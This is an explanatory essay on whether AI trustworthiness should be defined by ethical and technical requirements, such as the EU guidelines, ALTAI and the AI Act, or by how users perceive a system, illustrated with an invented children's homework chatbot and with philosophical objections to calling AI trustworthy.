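# Defining trustworthiness for AI systems: ethical requirements or user perception

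## Trust, trustworthiness and the two ways to define them

Governments, companies and researchers use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence systems that deserve people's trust, but they disagree on what makes a system deserve it. Some call a system trustworthy if it meets stated ethical and technical requirements, such as safety, privacy and transparency. Others call it trustworthy if its users see it that way. The two definitions often agree, but they differ when people trust a system that fails the requirements or refuse to trust one that meets them. For example, a child can easily trust a chatbot that fails the privacy requirements, because she can tell whether it is friendly but not where it sends what she types.

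Trust is a person's attitude, and trustworthiness is whatever makes a system worthy of that attitude. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers on responsible AI that discuss trust and found that researchers often used the two words interchangeably. This makes the disagreement over how to define trustworthiness hard to see.

### Trust and reliance

One of the most cited definitions of trust in AI comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could be harmed. The agent may be a person or a machine, although some philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but not trust them. The conditions narrow the definition. A pupil who does not care whether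 her homework is right has no goal for a chatbot to help her achieve, and one who checks every answer in a textbook faces little uncertainty.

Reliance is acting on what a system says or does. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because he knows that their manager will punish the colleague for any damage. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) use this case in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* to separate trust from cooperation. Similarly, a child who copies down a chatbot's answer ten minutes before class may be relying on it without trusting it.

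The gap also appears in research on AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their own judgements about as much after advice from either. Everett and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat use of AI as evidence that the public trusts it.

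Mayer and colleagues define trust a little differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. That is closer to an intention than to an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, uses risk to connect the attitude to the intention. A person weighs her attitude against the danger she perceives, and this determines how willing she is to go ahead. A parent might think equally well of a chatbot's spelling and its medical knowledge, but let it help only with spelling because a medical mistake seems more dangerous. Using "trust" only for the attitude allows "reliance" to be used for the act.

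### Calibrated trust and overtrust

Lee and See's opening cases include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted its navigation system, meaning their trust exceeded what the system could do. They did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators at paper mills trusted automatic controllers too little, which Lee and See call distrust. They rejected the controllers and so lost some of the benefit. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system actually performs or behaves.

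Trust can match a system's capability overall and still be misplaced, and Lee and See add two further measures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. If a chatbot's accuracy fell by half and a child's trust barely changed, her trust would have poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to particular functions of a system or particular times. A child who trusts a chatbot equally in arithmetic, where it is excellent, and in history, where it is poor, may have about the right amount of trust on average but too little in arithmetic and too much in history.

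Lee and See plot trust against an axis labeled "Automation capability (trustworthiness)". Equating capability with trustworthiness is reasonable for an autopilot but too narrow for a chatbot that talks to children, because a very capable chatbot can still reveal their secrets.

### What people believe about those they trust

Mayer and colleagues set out to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another. They drew three qualities from earlier research: ability, benevolence and integrity. Surveys and experiments on trust in machines still measure versions of them. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how far the trusting person believes the other wants to do her good, apart from any profit to himself. Integrity is her perception that he keeps to principles she accepts. In their example, a mentor who knows the company thoroughly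 and deals honestly with everyone may have no attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess her mistakes to him. A kind mentor who does not understand the company could damage her career by telling the wrong people about them.

Lee and See adapt these qualities to machines. Ability becomes performance (what the automation does), integrity becomes process (how it operates), and benevolence becomes purpose (why its designers built it). The last change shifts attention from the machine to the people who made it. Duenser and Douglas similarly separate reliance on a technology from trust in its supplier, though a child who finds a chatbot kind may not have a supplier in mind.

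People also differ in their propensity to trust, even before they meet any particular system. This propensity is a general tendency to trust other people or, in research on machines, technology. It is not the same as gullibility. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

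Mayer and colleagues define benevolence and integrity by what the trusting person believes, and their diagram groups both with ability under "Factors of Perceived Trustworthiness". This is right for their purpose, since an employee acts on her perception of her manager's integrity. But they do not seem to claim that her perception determines whether he deserves her trust. They describe people with "blind trust", who keep trusting where most others would agree that trust is unwarranted. This description makes sense only if something besides a person's own perception determines whether trust is warranted.

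### The requirements definition and the perception definition

According to the requirements definition, a system is trustworthy if it meets stated ethical and technical requirements, whatever its users think of it. The best-known list, from the European Union, has seven requirements. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, offer a compact version in which a system is trustworthy in a given scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario, and trustworthy without qualification when it does so in every scenario it is meant to handle. The user supplies the requirements, but a tester can establish whether the system satisfies them without asking her opinion. When the users are children, an adult has to write the requirements, because few eight-year-olds will ask for data protection.

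According to the perception definition, a system is trustworthy to the degree that its users judge it to deserve trust. This judgement is called perceived trustworthiness, and the dispute is over whether trustworthiness consists in it. Liebherr and colleagues note that much of social science defines trustworthiness "in terms of perceived trust". Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness and point out that a system can have either without the other.

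A definition of trustworthiness based on user perception must specify whose perception counts. It could be each individual user's, in which case the same system can be trustworthy for one person and untrustworthy for another. It could be the average user's, which gives a single figure for each population. Or it could be that of a well-informed user, who knows how the system performs and what it does with people's data.

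### An invented example: the homework chatbot

In a hypothetical example, a school gives its pupils a homework chatbot, which is a conversational agent (a program that talks with people by voice or text). The school requires it to answer at least 75 out of 100 questions correctly and keep pupils' data private. It meets both requirements, with 80 correct answers. One child accepts 98 of the 100 answers, including at least 18 wrong ones. When her teacher asks her to rate how clever, kind and honest the chatbot is, her ratings average 4 out of 5.

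The chatbot is trustworthy under the requirements definition and highly trustworthy under the perception definition. The user still overtrusts it if she accepts its answers because she trusts them and not because she is in a hurry.

Now the company gives the chatbot a warmer voice and changes nothing else. The child's rating rises to 4.8, and she accepts all 100 answers, including the 20 that are wrong. The chatbot's trustworthiness is unchanged under the requirements definition but has increased under the perception definition, even though its answers are no more accurate and the child now accepts more of the wrong ones.

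Then the chatbot leaks her conversations, and nobody tells her. It now fails the privacy requirement, so it is no longer trustworthy by the requirements definition. Her rating stays at 4.8, so by the perception definition it is still more trustworthy than it was on the first day.

Suppose a classmate dislikes the new voice and rates the chatbot at 2. If any user's attitude counts, the chatbot is trustworthy for her and not for him, and they have no further fact to argue about. Averaging the class's ratings removes the conflict, but the average doesn't reflect the leak because none of the pupils knows about it. The average also depends on whose ratings are included. Everett and colleagues report a review in which countries' average trust in AI systems ranged from 47.39 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a single chatbot received ratings that far apart, it would count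 as more trustworthy in one country than in the other. Everett and colleagues caution that differences between countries may partly reflect who took part and how people in each place use rating scales. This is a further problem for defining trustworthiness by the average user's attitude, because that definition relies only on the ratings.

A well-informed user would know about both the 20 errors and the leak, and would presumably judge the chatbot less trustworthy, in agreement with the requirements definition. But someone has to decide what she must be informed about. That means naming accuracy, data protection and whatever else matters, which is close to writing a set of requirements. Her judgement is still useful for weighing these against each other, because she can decide whether a small leak is worse than a large number of wrong answers, which a list of requirements may not settle.

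### What users' attitudes are for

Users' attitudes can play three different roles in an account of trustworthiness, and writers easily confuse them. The perception definition equates trustworthiness with these attitudes, which makes overtrust hard to describe. If the child's own perception determines how trustworthy the chatbot is, she can hardly think too well of it. The average-user and well-informed versions leave some room for overtrust, since she can trust the chatbot more than her class does, or more than an informed adult would.

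Attitudes can instead be treated as evidence of trustworthiness, with trustworthiness itself defined in some other way. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks they are poor evidence. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a talk about financial audits, she cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of people said they trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. She argues that such figures are no use for judging which doctors or journalists deserve trust, because people can hold an attitude without any regard to the evidence. She adds that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed. Her argument is strongest for qualities that users cannot observe, such as how their data is handled. It is weaker where users get regular feedback. For example, if pupils use a chatbot for their arithmetic homework and a teacher marks it every week, the pupils' opinions are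 some evidence of how accurate the chatbot is.

Finally, someone may want to influence people's attitudes. O'Neill observes elsewhere that information about attitudes is useful to political parties, advertisers and others who hope to do this. The warmer voice has this kind of influence, whether or not the company intended it. A designer could use the same information to help the child, for instance by making the chatbot express doubt where it often errs, so that she accepts fewer wrong answers. Everett and colleagues advise developers to aim for trustworthy systems rather than trusted ones. Aiming to meet the ethical requirements will not reliably produce trust. Of the papers that Duenser and Douglas reviewed, 108 discussed trust in connection with transparency or explanations of how a system works. Many assumed that these build trust, but the experimental evidence was unclear, and in some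 cases transparency lowered trust.

Crossing the child's trust with the school's requirements gives four combinations.

| | The child trusts the chatbot | The child does not trust the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **It meets the requirements** | Trustworthy by both definitions. She gets useful help, though she may still accept too many answers. | Trustworthy by the requirements definition only. She loses help that she could have had. |
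| **It fails the requirements** | Trustworthy by the perception definition only. She is exposed to harm and has no reason to look for it. | Untrustworthy by both definitions. Her distrust gives her some protection. |

The definitions conflict in two of the four cells. Even the top left cell has a problem, because a system can meet a threshold such as 75 correct answers in 100 while a child trusts it as if it were never wrong.

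Anyone who calls a system trustworthy takes a position, often without saying so, on who judges it, what evidence they use, what the judgement takes into account and what it leaves out. The judge could be the child, her parents, the company or an outside tester. A questionnaire, a log of accepted answers and a security audit can each support a different conclusion. The child's score of 4.8 reflects the voice but not the leak, which the school's two requirements do cover. Those requirements leave out the 20 wrong answers that she believed.

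## The European guidelines: trustworthiness as a list of requirements

The European Union's seven requirements were written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up in June 2018. The group's 52 members came from universities, industry and politics, according to *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a later review of its work. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented its final guidelines in April 2019.

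In *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the European Commission summarises the group's definition as three components, all of which a system needs. Trustworthy AI should be lawful (respecting all applicable laws), ethical (respecting ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and in its social setting. The guidelines leave lawfulness to existing law and deal with the other two. Robustness matters because a system built with good intentions can still do harm, for example if a homework chatbot gives a child bad medical advice.

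The ethical component rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) found that other frameworks agree on these four principles, although the wording varies. The principles are too broad to test, so the expert group derived seven requirements from them. It then wrote questions for each requirement and published them as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist for organisations that build, buy or use AI.

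| Requirement | Main questions in ALTAI | One of them, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 11 | Could users over-rely on the system? |
| Technical robustness and safety | 21 | Do you have a tested fallback plan for errors? |
| Privacy and data governance | 6 | Did you use personal data to develop the system? |
| Transparency | 5 | Did you explain the system's decisions to users? |
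| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | Can people with disabilities use the interface? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 8 | Could the system harm society or democracy? |
| Accountability | 8 | Can independent third parties audit the system? |

That makes 69 questions, many with sub-questions. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI in hospitals, gives a different count, 63.

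None of the 69 numbered questions mentions children, though a sub-question on fairness names elderly people and people with disabilities as groups to consult. The expert group put children's rights in a separate box, within a fundamental rights assessment that organisations should complete before starting the list. The box has one question on whether the system respects the rights of the child, including the child's best interests, and two on whether the organisation tests for harm to children and corrects it. A company that skips the box could answer every numbered question without considering children. Researchers have since applied ALTAI to a storytelling agent for children.

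### Users' trust in the guidelines

The guidelines clearly define trustworthiness by ethical requirements rather than user perception, because none of the seven requirements is that people trust the system. The High-Level Expert Group on AI did predict in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that an ethical approach "will generate user trust". In ALTAI, the group made the weaker claim that a trustworthy approach provides "the foundation" on which people can trust that AI is lawful, ethical and robust.

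The 2019 guidelines also consider the people and organisations behind an AI system. They compare AI with aviation, nuclear power and food safety, where trust depends on inspectors and companies as well as the aircraft, reactor or food. A parent's trust in a homework chatbot, for example, may really be trust in the school that chose it.

The expert group still makes one optimistic prediction, that explainability is "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust", although Duenser and Douglas found the experimental evidence on transparency and trust unclear. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) give an example from outside AI. The UK began to require annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, partly to make science more trustworthy, but this seems only to have increased public mistrust of scientists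 and drug companies. They do not conclude that transparency is a mistake, and it can be a good requirement even where it fails to produce trust.

ALTAI also treats some kinds of trust as a danger. It includes questions about whether users could over-rely on a system or become attached to it, and what the organisation has done about this. A note on accuracy explains that users' confidence depends on how well their expectations fit the system's performance. This is close to Lee and See's idea of calibration.

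The school's two requirements for the invented homework chatbot did not cover the effect of its warmer voice. A school that used ALTAI would have had to consider whether the voice encouraged over-reliance. A definition based on requirements can therefore account for overtrust, if the list includes it. The child's high opinion of the chatbot would then be a reason to investigate it.

### Transparency, from principle to measurement

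Transparency comes from the principle of explicability. If a school rejects a pupil because of a score from a program, her parents cannot properly contest the decision without knowing how the program produced the score. The guidelines divide transparency into three parts. Traceability means keeping a record of the data and processes behind an output. Explainability means being able to explain the output to non-experts. Communication means telling users what the system can and cannot do.

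ALTAI has five main questions on these. In short, an organisation has to consider whether it

- can trace what the system did throughout its life cycle;
- explained the system's decisions to users;
- continuously surveys users to find out whether they understand those decisions;
- tells users of chatbots and similar systems that they are not talking to a human;
- informs users about the purpose, criteria and limitations of the system's decisions.

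The sub-questions are more specific, such as whether the organisation can identify the data behind a particular decision and whether it has told users about the system's error rate. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) matches ALTAI's requirements with evidence that a hospital could ask for. For transparency, it lists logs of where data and models came from, an explanation for each case, and a model card (a short document describing a model's intended use and limits).

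The school could measure these. It could take 100 of the chatbot's answers and count how many it can trace to a specific model version. It could tell pupils that the chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and a week later count how many pupils remember. It could also show them ten answers with explanations, some of them wrong, and count how many errors they spot.

Each number measures only part of the principle. A complete log helps an auditor but not a pupil who never sees it. A fluent explanation could make a wrong answer more convincing, so that more pupils say they understand while fewer spot the error. In a survey with only the question "Do you understand?", this would look like an improvement. The expert group also accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In those cases it recommends other measures, such as traceability and audits. How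 much explanation a system needs depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

### Metrics, judgement and the missing pass mark

Some of ALTAI's other questions can also be answered with a number, such as those about a system's accuracy, energy use, carbon emissions or how long it will receive security updates. Others concern things that have no standard measure, such as "disproportionate attachment" to a chatbot or harm to democracy. In their review of 183 publications, Kowald and colleagues similarly argue that technical requirements such as robustness can rely on established metrics and tests, while human-centred ones call for judgements about ethics, law and culture.

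Even the technical metrics involve judgement, because someone has to choose them. The expert group warns that accuracy may not be the best measure for a given application. Suppose that 25 of the homework chatbot's 100 questions are about history and that all 20 errors are among them. It is right 80% of the time overall but only 20% of the time in history. It passes the school's test of 75 correct answers in 100, yet a child who uses it for history will mostly get wrong answers. Fairness involves a similar choice. ALTAI includes questions on whether the organisation considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, and whether it has metrics for the one it chose.

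Many of the questions are more about the organisation than the system. They begin "Did you put in place" or "Did you establish", so an honest yes shows only that a procedure exists. A company can have a procedure to prevent over-reliance and still have half its users over-rely on its product.

The people who answer the questions usually have a stake in the result. The expert group recommends a team that could include designers, developers, data scientists, purchasing staff, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. It encourages organisations to involve everyone affected, but nothing obliges a company to ask a child or a parent. Answering also takes expertise. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* argues that a yes or no is not enough, because developers must justify choosing one safeguard over another. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (2023) reports that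 partners in SHAPES, a project that used ALTAI in its pilots, found it reliable and easy to use. It also cites a study in which researchers were unsure whether ALTAI's definitions covered their work.

ALTAI has no pass mark. The expert group meant it for flexible self-assessment, and organisations may leave out questions or add their own. Two companies' answers may therefore not be comparable. The group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI complies with the seven requirements. An online version does produce scores. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025) describes a team that used it on an industrial system and got a diagram with one score for each requirement. Human agency and societal well-being scored lower than the rest, but the tool recommended no improvements for either. The Insight Centre's *How to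 complete ALTAI* explains that the results are confidential to the organisation that answers, so a parent would see them only if the company shared them.

ALTAI also does not weight the requirements. The number of questions for each, such as 21 for robustness and 5 for transparency, does not indicate its importance. Weights would be hard to set because the requirements can conflict. If the school logs every conversation in full, it can trace the chatbot's mistakes, but it also stores everything the children typed. The expert group wants organisations to identify such conflicts, evaluate the risks and document their decisions, but it does not tell them which requirement should take priority. Anyone who wants to reach a verdict using the list has to add priorities and thresholds, such as the school's minimum for correct answers.

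### What researchers measure

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers define and measure trustworthiness at two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency). They found 241 articles published since 2018 that use the word "trustworthiness", excluded 6 extended abstracts, screened the other 235 and analysed 43. They compared definitions using a standard from ISO, the international standards body, whose definition of trustworthiness refers to the user.

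They found that researchers had made progress in defining technical attributes such as robustness and transparency, but often at the expense of social and ethical questions. They also describe trustworthiness as a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it. If they are right, research has helped least with the parts of the European list that most need judgement, even at conferences founded to connect computer science with other fields.

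The way the review selected articles may exaggerate the imbalance. Mehrotra and colleagues excluded articles that discuss the need for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it, which probably removed some of the more social and philosophical work. They also searched for a single word, so a study of how chatbots affect families would be missed unless it used that word. The coding also took some judgement. Three researchers independently coded a quarter of the articles, and their average agreement was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

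The review also separates three kinds of values, which is useful for reading ALTAI. Intended values are what designers aim for, embodied values are what they build into the system, and realised values are what happens in practice. A company may intend to protect children's privacy and build in encryption, but a child may still tell the chatbot her address because it seems friendly. Questions about procedures mostly concern intended and embodied values. To find out about realised values, someone has to watch children use the system.

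### From guidelines to law: the AI Act

The guidelines were voluntary. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is binding. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (Ho and Caals, 2024) points out that the Act lists all seven requirements as non-binding principles in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. The Act's binding duties depend on how much risk a system poses, and Ho and Caals accept that it will therefore treat the principles unevenly.

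The Act sets four levels of risk and bans practices with unacceptable risks. High-risk systems need risk management, good data, technical documentation, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. They also carry the CE mark, which is found on toys and kettles too. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be disclosed as AI, and the Act places almost no requirements on the rest. Makers of general-purpose models, which many chatbots run on, have separate obligations.

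Several provisions concern age or directly affect children. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, added a ban and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | February 2025 |
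| Ban on inferring pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | August 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for certain uses, including school admissions, marking and exam monitoring | 2 December 2027 |
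| High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which in the 2024 text include some toys | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of high-risk systems must also consider whether their system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18. This duty is the closest the Act comes to ALTAI's box on children's rights, but the Act's strictest duties, including this one, do not apply to many of the systems that children are most likely to confide in. The provider of a companion chatbot that a child talks to every evening may have to do little more under the Act than disclose that the chatbot is AI and avoid the banned practices, although data protection law still applies. A homework chatbot that only answers questions would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if it also marked the homework and used the marks to decide what each pupil studies next.

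### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

Laux and colleagues, writing mainly about AI in public services, object that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal was meant to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness" by requiring a conformity assessment before a high-risk system could go on the market. A system could pass only if its remaining risks were acceptable, so they argue that it in effect counted as trustworthy once somebody had judged those risks acceptable.

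Acceptable risk and trustworthiness do not always go together. A fortune-telling toy poses an acceptable risk because little depends on it, but no child should trust its predictions. A surgical robot may deserve a great deal of trust and still be dangerous enough to need strict controls.

Laux and colleagues are especially concerned about who judges how much risk is acceptable. Under the proposal, developers would mostly make this judgement, and many could rely on internal checks without an outside auditor. Developers know the technology best, but they also want to sell it. The judgement is also partly a question of values, and engineering expertise gives nobody a special right to make it for everyone else. The proposal gave no defined role to the people affected by a system's decisions. Some of them may have good reason to reject the experts' assurance, for example if they belong to a group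 that institutions have treated badly.

Laux and colleagues also object to the timing of certification. A certificate issued before launch divides systems into trustworthy and untrustworthy, but they think an institution has to maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability. The homework chatbot, for example, passed its privacy test on the first day but later leaked a child's conversations.

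Ho and Caals reply that the Act treats acceptable risk as a means of bringing AI systems into line with the law's wider aims, including the seven principles and fundamental rights, and does not equate it with trustworthiness. They also describe trustworthiness as a concern for the whole system of regulators, providers and users. The final Act supports them on timing by requiring continuous risk management, with regular review, throughout a high-risk system's life. Accuracy and security come in degrees, so any law that allows only some systems onto the market must decide how much of each is enough, even if it rests on a much richer idea of trustworthiness.

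This reply answers the charge of confusion better than it answers the worry about who decides. The final Act still requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment first. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino examined the proposal's test for how far providers must reduce risks, and looked to reasonableness as one principle for deciding when they have done enough. But a company and a parent may disagree about what is reasonable. The problem is harder for fundamental rights, which Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) identify in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* as the main source of difficulty in regulating AI by risk. A tester can count a chatbot's wrong answers, but counting can't determine how many leaked conversations a child should have to accept in exchange for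 better homework help.

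## The proposal to stop calling AI trustworthy

Some philosophers object that both definitions misuse the word "trustworthy". In their view only people, and perhaps organisations, can deserve trust. A chatbot that meets every requirement on a list is then at most reliable, and users who perceive it as trustworthy are mistaken. The objection has four steps:

1. Trust differs from reliance because people we trust can betray us, whereas things we merely rely on can only disappoint us.
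2. Betraying someone takes a capacity for goodwill, or at least responsibility for one's actions.
3. AI systems have neither.
4. AI systems can therefore be reliable but not trustworthy.

### Baier on trust and reliance

The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to the philosopher Annette Baier. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) describes trust as reliance on another's goodwill. She gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill. People who stop trusting one another may still rely on one another in other ways. For example, shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop may lose their trust in one another and rely instead on everyone's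 fear of the new security guards.

Baier also thinks that trusting people means giving them some discretion. When one person trusts another with something she cares about, the other has to judge how best to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well, because the parents only left him in charge of the child. Discretion also makes trust risky, since people can abuse it and hide the abuse.

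In *Trust*, a pair of lectures, Baier (1991) concludes that trustworthiness is more than "mechanical dependability". Her example is a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son, Harold, into jumping into a swimming pool and fails to catch him, and Harold's mother slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father, who meant well, and distrusting his mother, although she would leap to defend him like "a well-programmed robot".

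A robot that follows a fixed program has no discretion to use well or badly. It is less clear that a chatbot has none. If a pupil doing her fractions homework with a chatbot writes that her grandmother has died, nobody has scripted the reply, and some replies would be much better than others. Chatbots' lack of goodwill is a better reason to deny that they can be trustworthy than any lack of discretion.

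### Ryan's argument about AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses the distinction to argue against the European guidelines, which apply the idea of trust to the technology as well as the people behind it. It compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what you want, whatever their reasons. On the affective account, you also expect them to act out of goodwill toward you. On the normative account, you expect them to act as they ought to, given their commitment to you.

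| What trust involves | Rational | Affective | Normative | Can AI meet the condition, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the other will act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that the other is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability to what the other does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The possibility of betrayal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A particular motive | No | Goodwill | Commitment | No |

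The rational account fits AI, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance rather than trust. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they can trust him, which seems wrong. Ryan also cites O'Neill's observation in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002) that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may still differ over whether to trust that person.

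Ryan uses a story by the philosopher Tavani to show that machines cannot betray anyone. In the story, Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, but Johnny-Bot, the robot chauffeur of their driverless car, will not drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but accepts that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal because its programming left it no choice.

Ryan argues that AI also lacks the motives that the affective and normative accounts require. It has no feelings, so it cannot be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it. It cannot bear moral responsibility either, and he worries that calling it trustworthy will help companies avoid theirs. If a driverless car crashes because of faulty software, the manufacturer should not be able to blame the car. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for organisations and the people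 in them.

Ryan's argument depends heavily on its first step, the claim that trust must involve more than prediction, such as the possibility of betrayal. His examples show that trust between people often involves more than prediction, but not that every use of the word must. Lee and See's definition of trust, for example, does not mention betrayal. Ryan's description of AI is also dated. He discusses systems built for limited tasks and describes their emotional responses as programmed in advance, whereas current chatbots handle many kinds of task and learn their responses from data. This change does not refute him, because a learned expression of sympathy may still come without any feeling.

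### Metzinger's criticism from inside the expert group

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the guidelines. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2019), he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also worried that robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. He thought the phrase was used to develop future markets and make an investment strategy look ethical.

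Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. He gave them similar praise in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, an article about their lack of absolute prohibitions. A year later, in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background, 2020), he and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

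Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, points out that the complaint about marketing is separate from the complaint about the concept. Coeckelbergh shared Metzinger's disappointment with the Commission, but he has also argued that people can have a kind of "quasi trust" in robots that seem to them like social beings. Ryan replies that this trust is misplaced. Replacing the word "trustworthy" would do little about marketing, since a company could advertise "reliable AI" just as cynically.

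### Trust in the people behind the system

Ryan accepts that people can trust the developers of AI and the organisations that use it. Some philosophers go further and hold that trust in a technology is always trust in people. In an example Freiman reports, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is really trusting the people who built and maintain it. Joanna Bryson, one of the critics in Freiman's survey, argues that AI companies can keep records of who did what and why, so people can hold them to account as they do car makers.

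Treating trust in an AI system as trust in its maker works well for the leak in the homework example, because a company that promised to keep the pupil's conversations private can betray the pupil, while a chatbot cannot. It works less well as a description of what users think. Duenser and Douglas point out that someone may distrust a company because its values differ from hers and still trust one of its products, or trust the regulations that the company follows. In that case, her trust in the product is not simply trust in its maker.

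Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, combines the two by requiring both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Song allows that future AI could have goodwill and so deserve trust itself. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to several critics, object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well and all the technology works. If they are right, a school that wants to establish whether a chatbot deserves its pupils' trust has to look at what happens to the pupils, as well as checking the software and the people one at a time.

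### A technical sense of "trustworthy"

A defender of the guidelines could also reply that "trustworthy" is a technical term. Physicists say that a person holding a heavy box motionless does no work on it, and nobody accuses them of misusing the word. The expert group could similarly say that by "trustworthy" it means lawful, ethical and robust, and that this meaning doesn't involve betrayal.

Ryan worries that the ordinary meaning of "trustworthy" will persist. People who hear that a chatbot is trustworthy may credit it with feelings, or blame it instead of its maker for harm. Ryan supports this prediction with argument, not experiments. His alternative, "reliable", would also need a technical sense, because a chatbot could reliably answer questions correctly and just as reliably send pupils' conversations to advertisers.

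"Trustworthy" is also too broad for a technical term. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) analysed roughly 100 guidelines and similar documents on AI ethics. These documents linked trustworthiness to transparency, safety, privacy, fairness, environmental well-being and even women's economic empowerment, but no principle appeared in all of them. Reinhardt warns that the word is becoming an umbrella term for everything "good", which researchers cannot turn into a working concept. Duenser and Douglas similarly fear that it will come to mean "any desirable feature for AI systems".

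Suppose two homework chatbots are identical except that one uses twice as much electricity. The wasteful one is worse for the environment, but it is hard to see why a pupil should trust its answers less. Anyone who counts electricity use toward trustworthiness has to explain how the two are connected. Transparency, the principle that writers most often link to trust, raises a different problem. Reinhardt notes that people need trust where they are uncertain, so learning how a system works can reduce their need for it. For example, a parent who checks every answer a chatbot gives her son hardly needs to trust it.

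### Trustworthiness without motives

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, make a related complaint about lists of requirements. Even if a list picks out the right systems, it does not show why explainability, for example, belongs on it. They also think Baier's account is too centred on humans, because one self-driving car can be more trustworthy than another although neither has goodwill.

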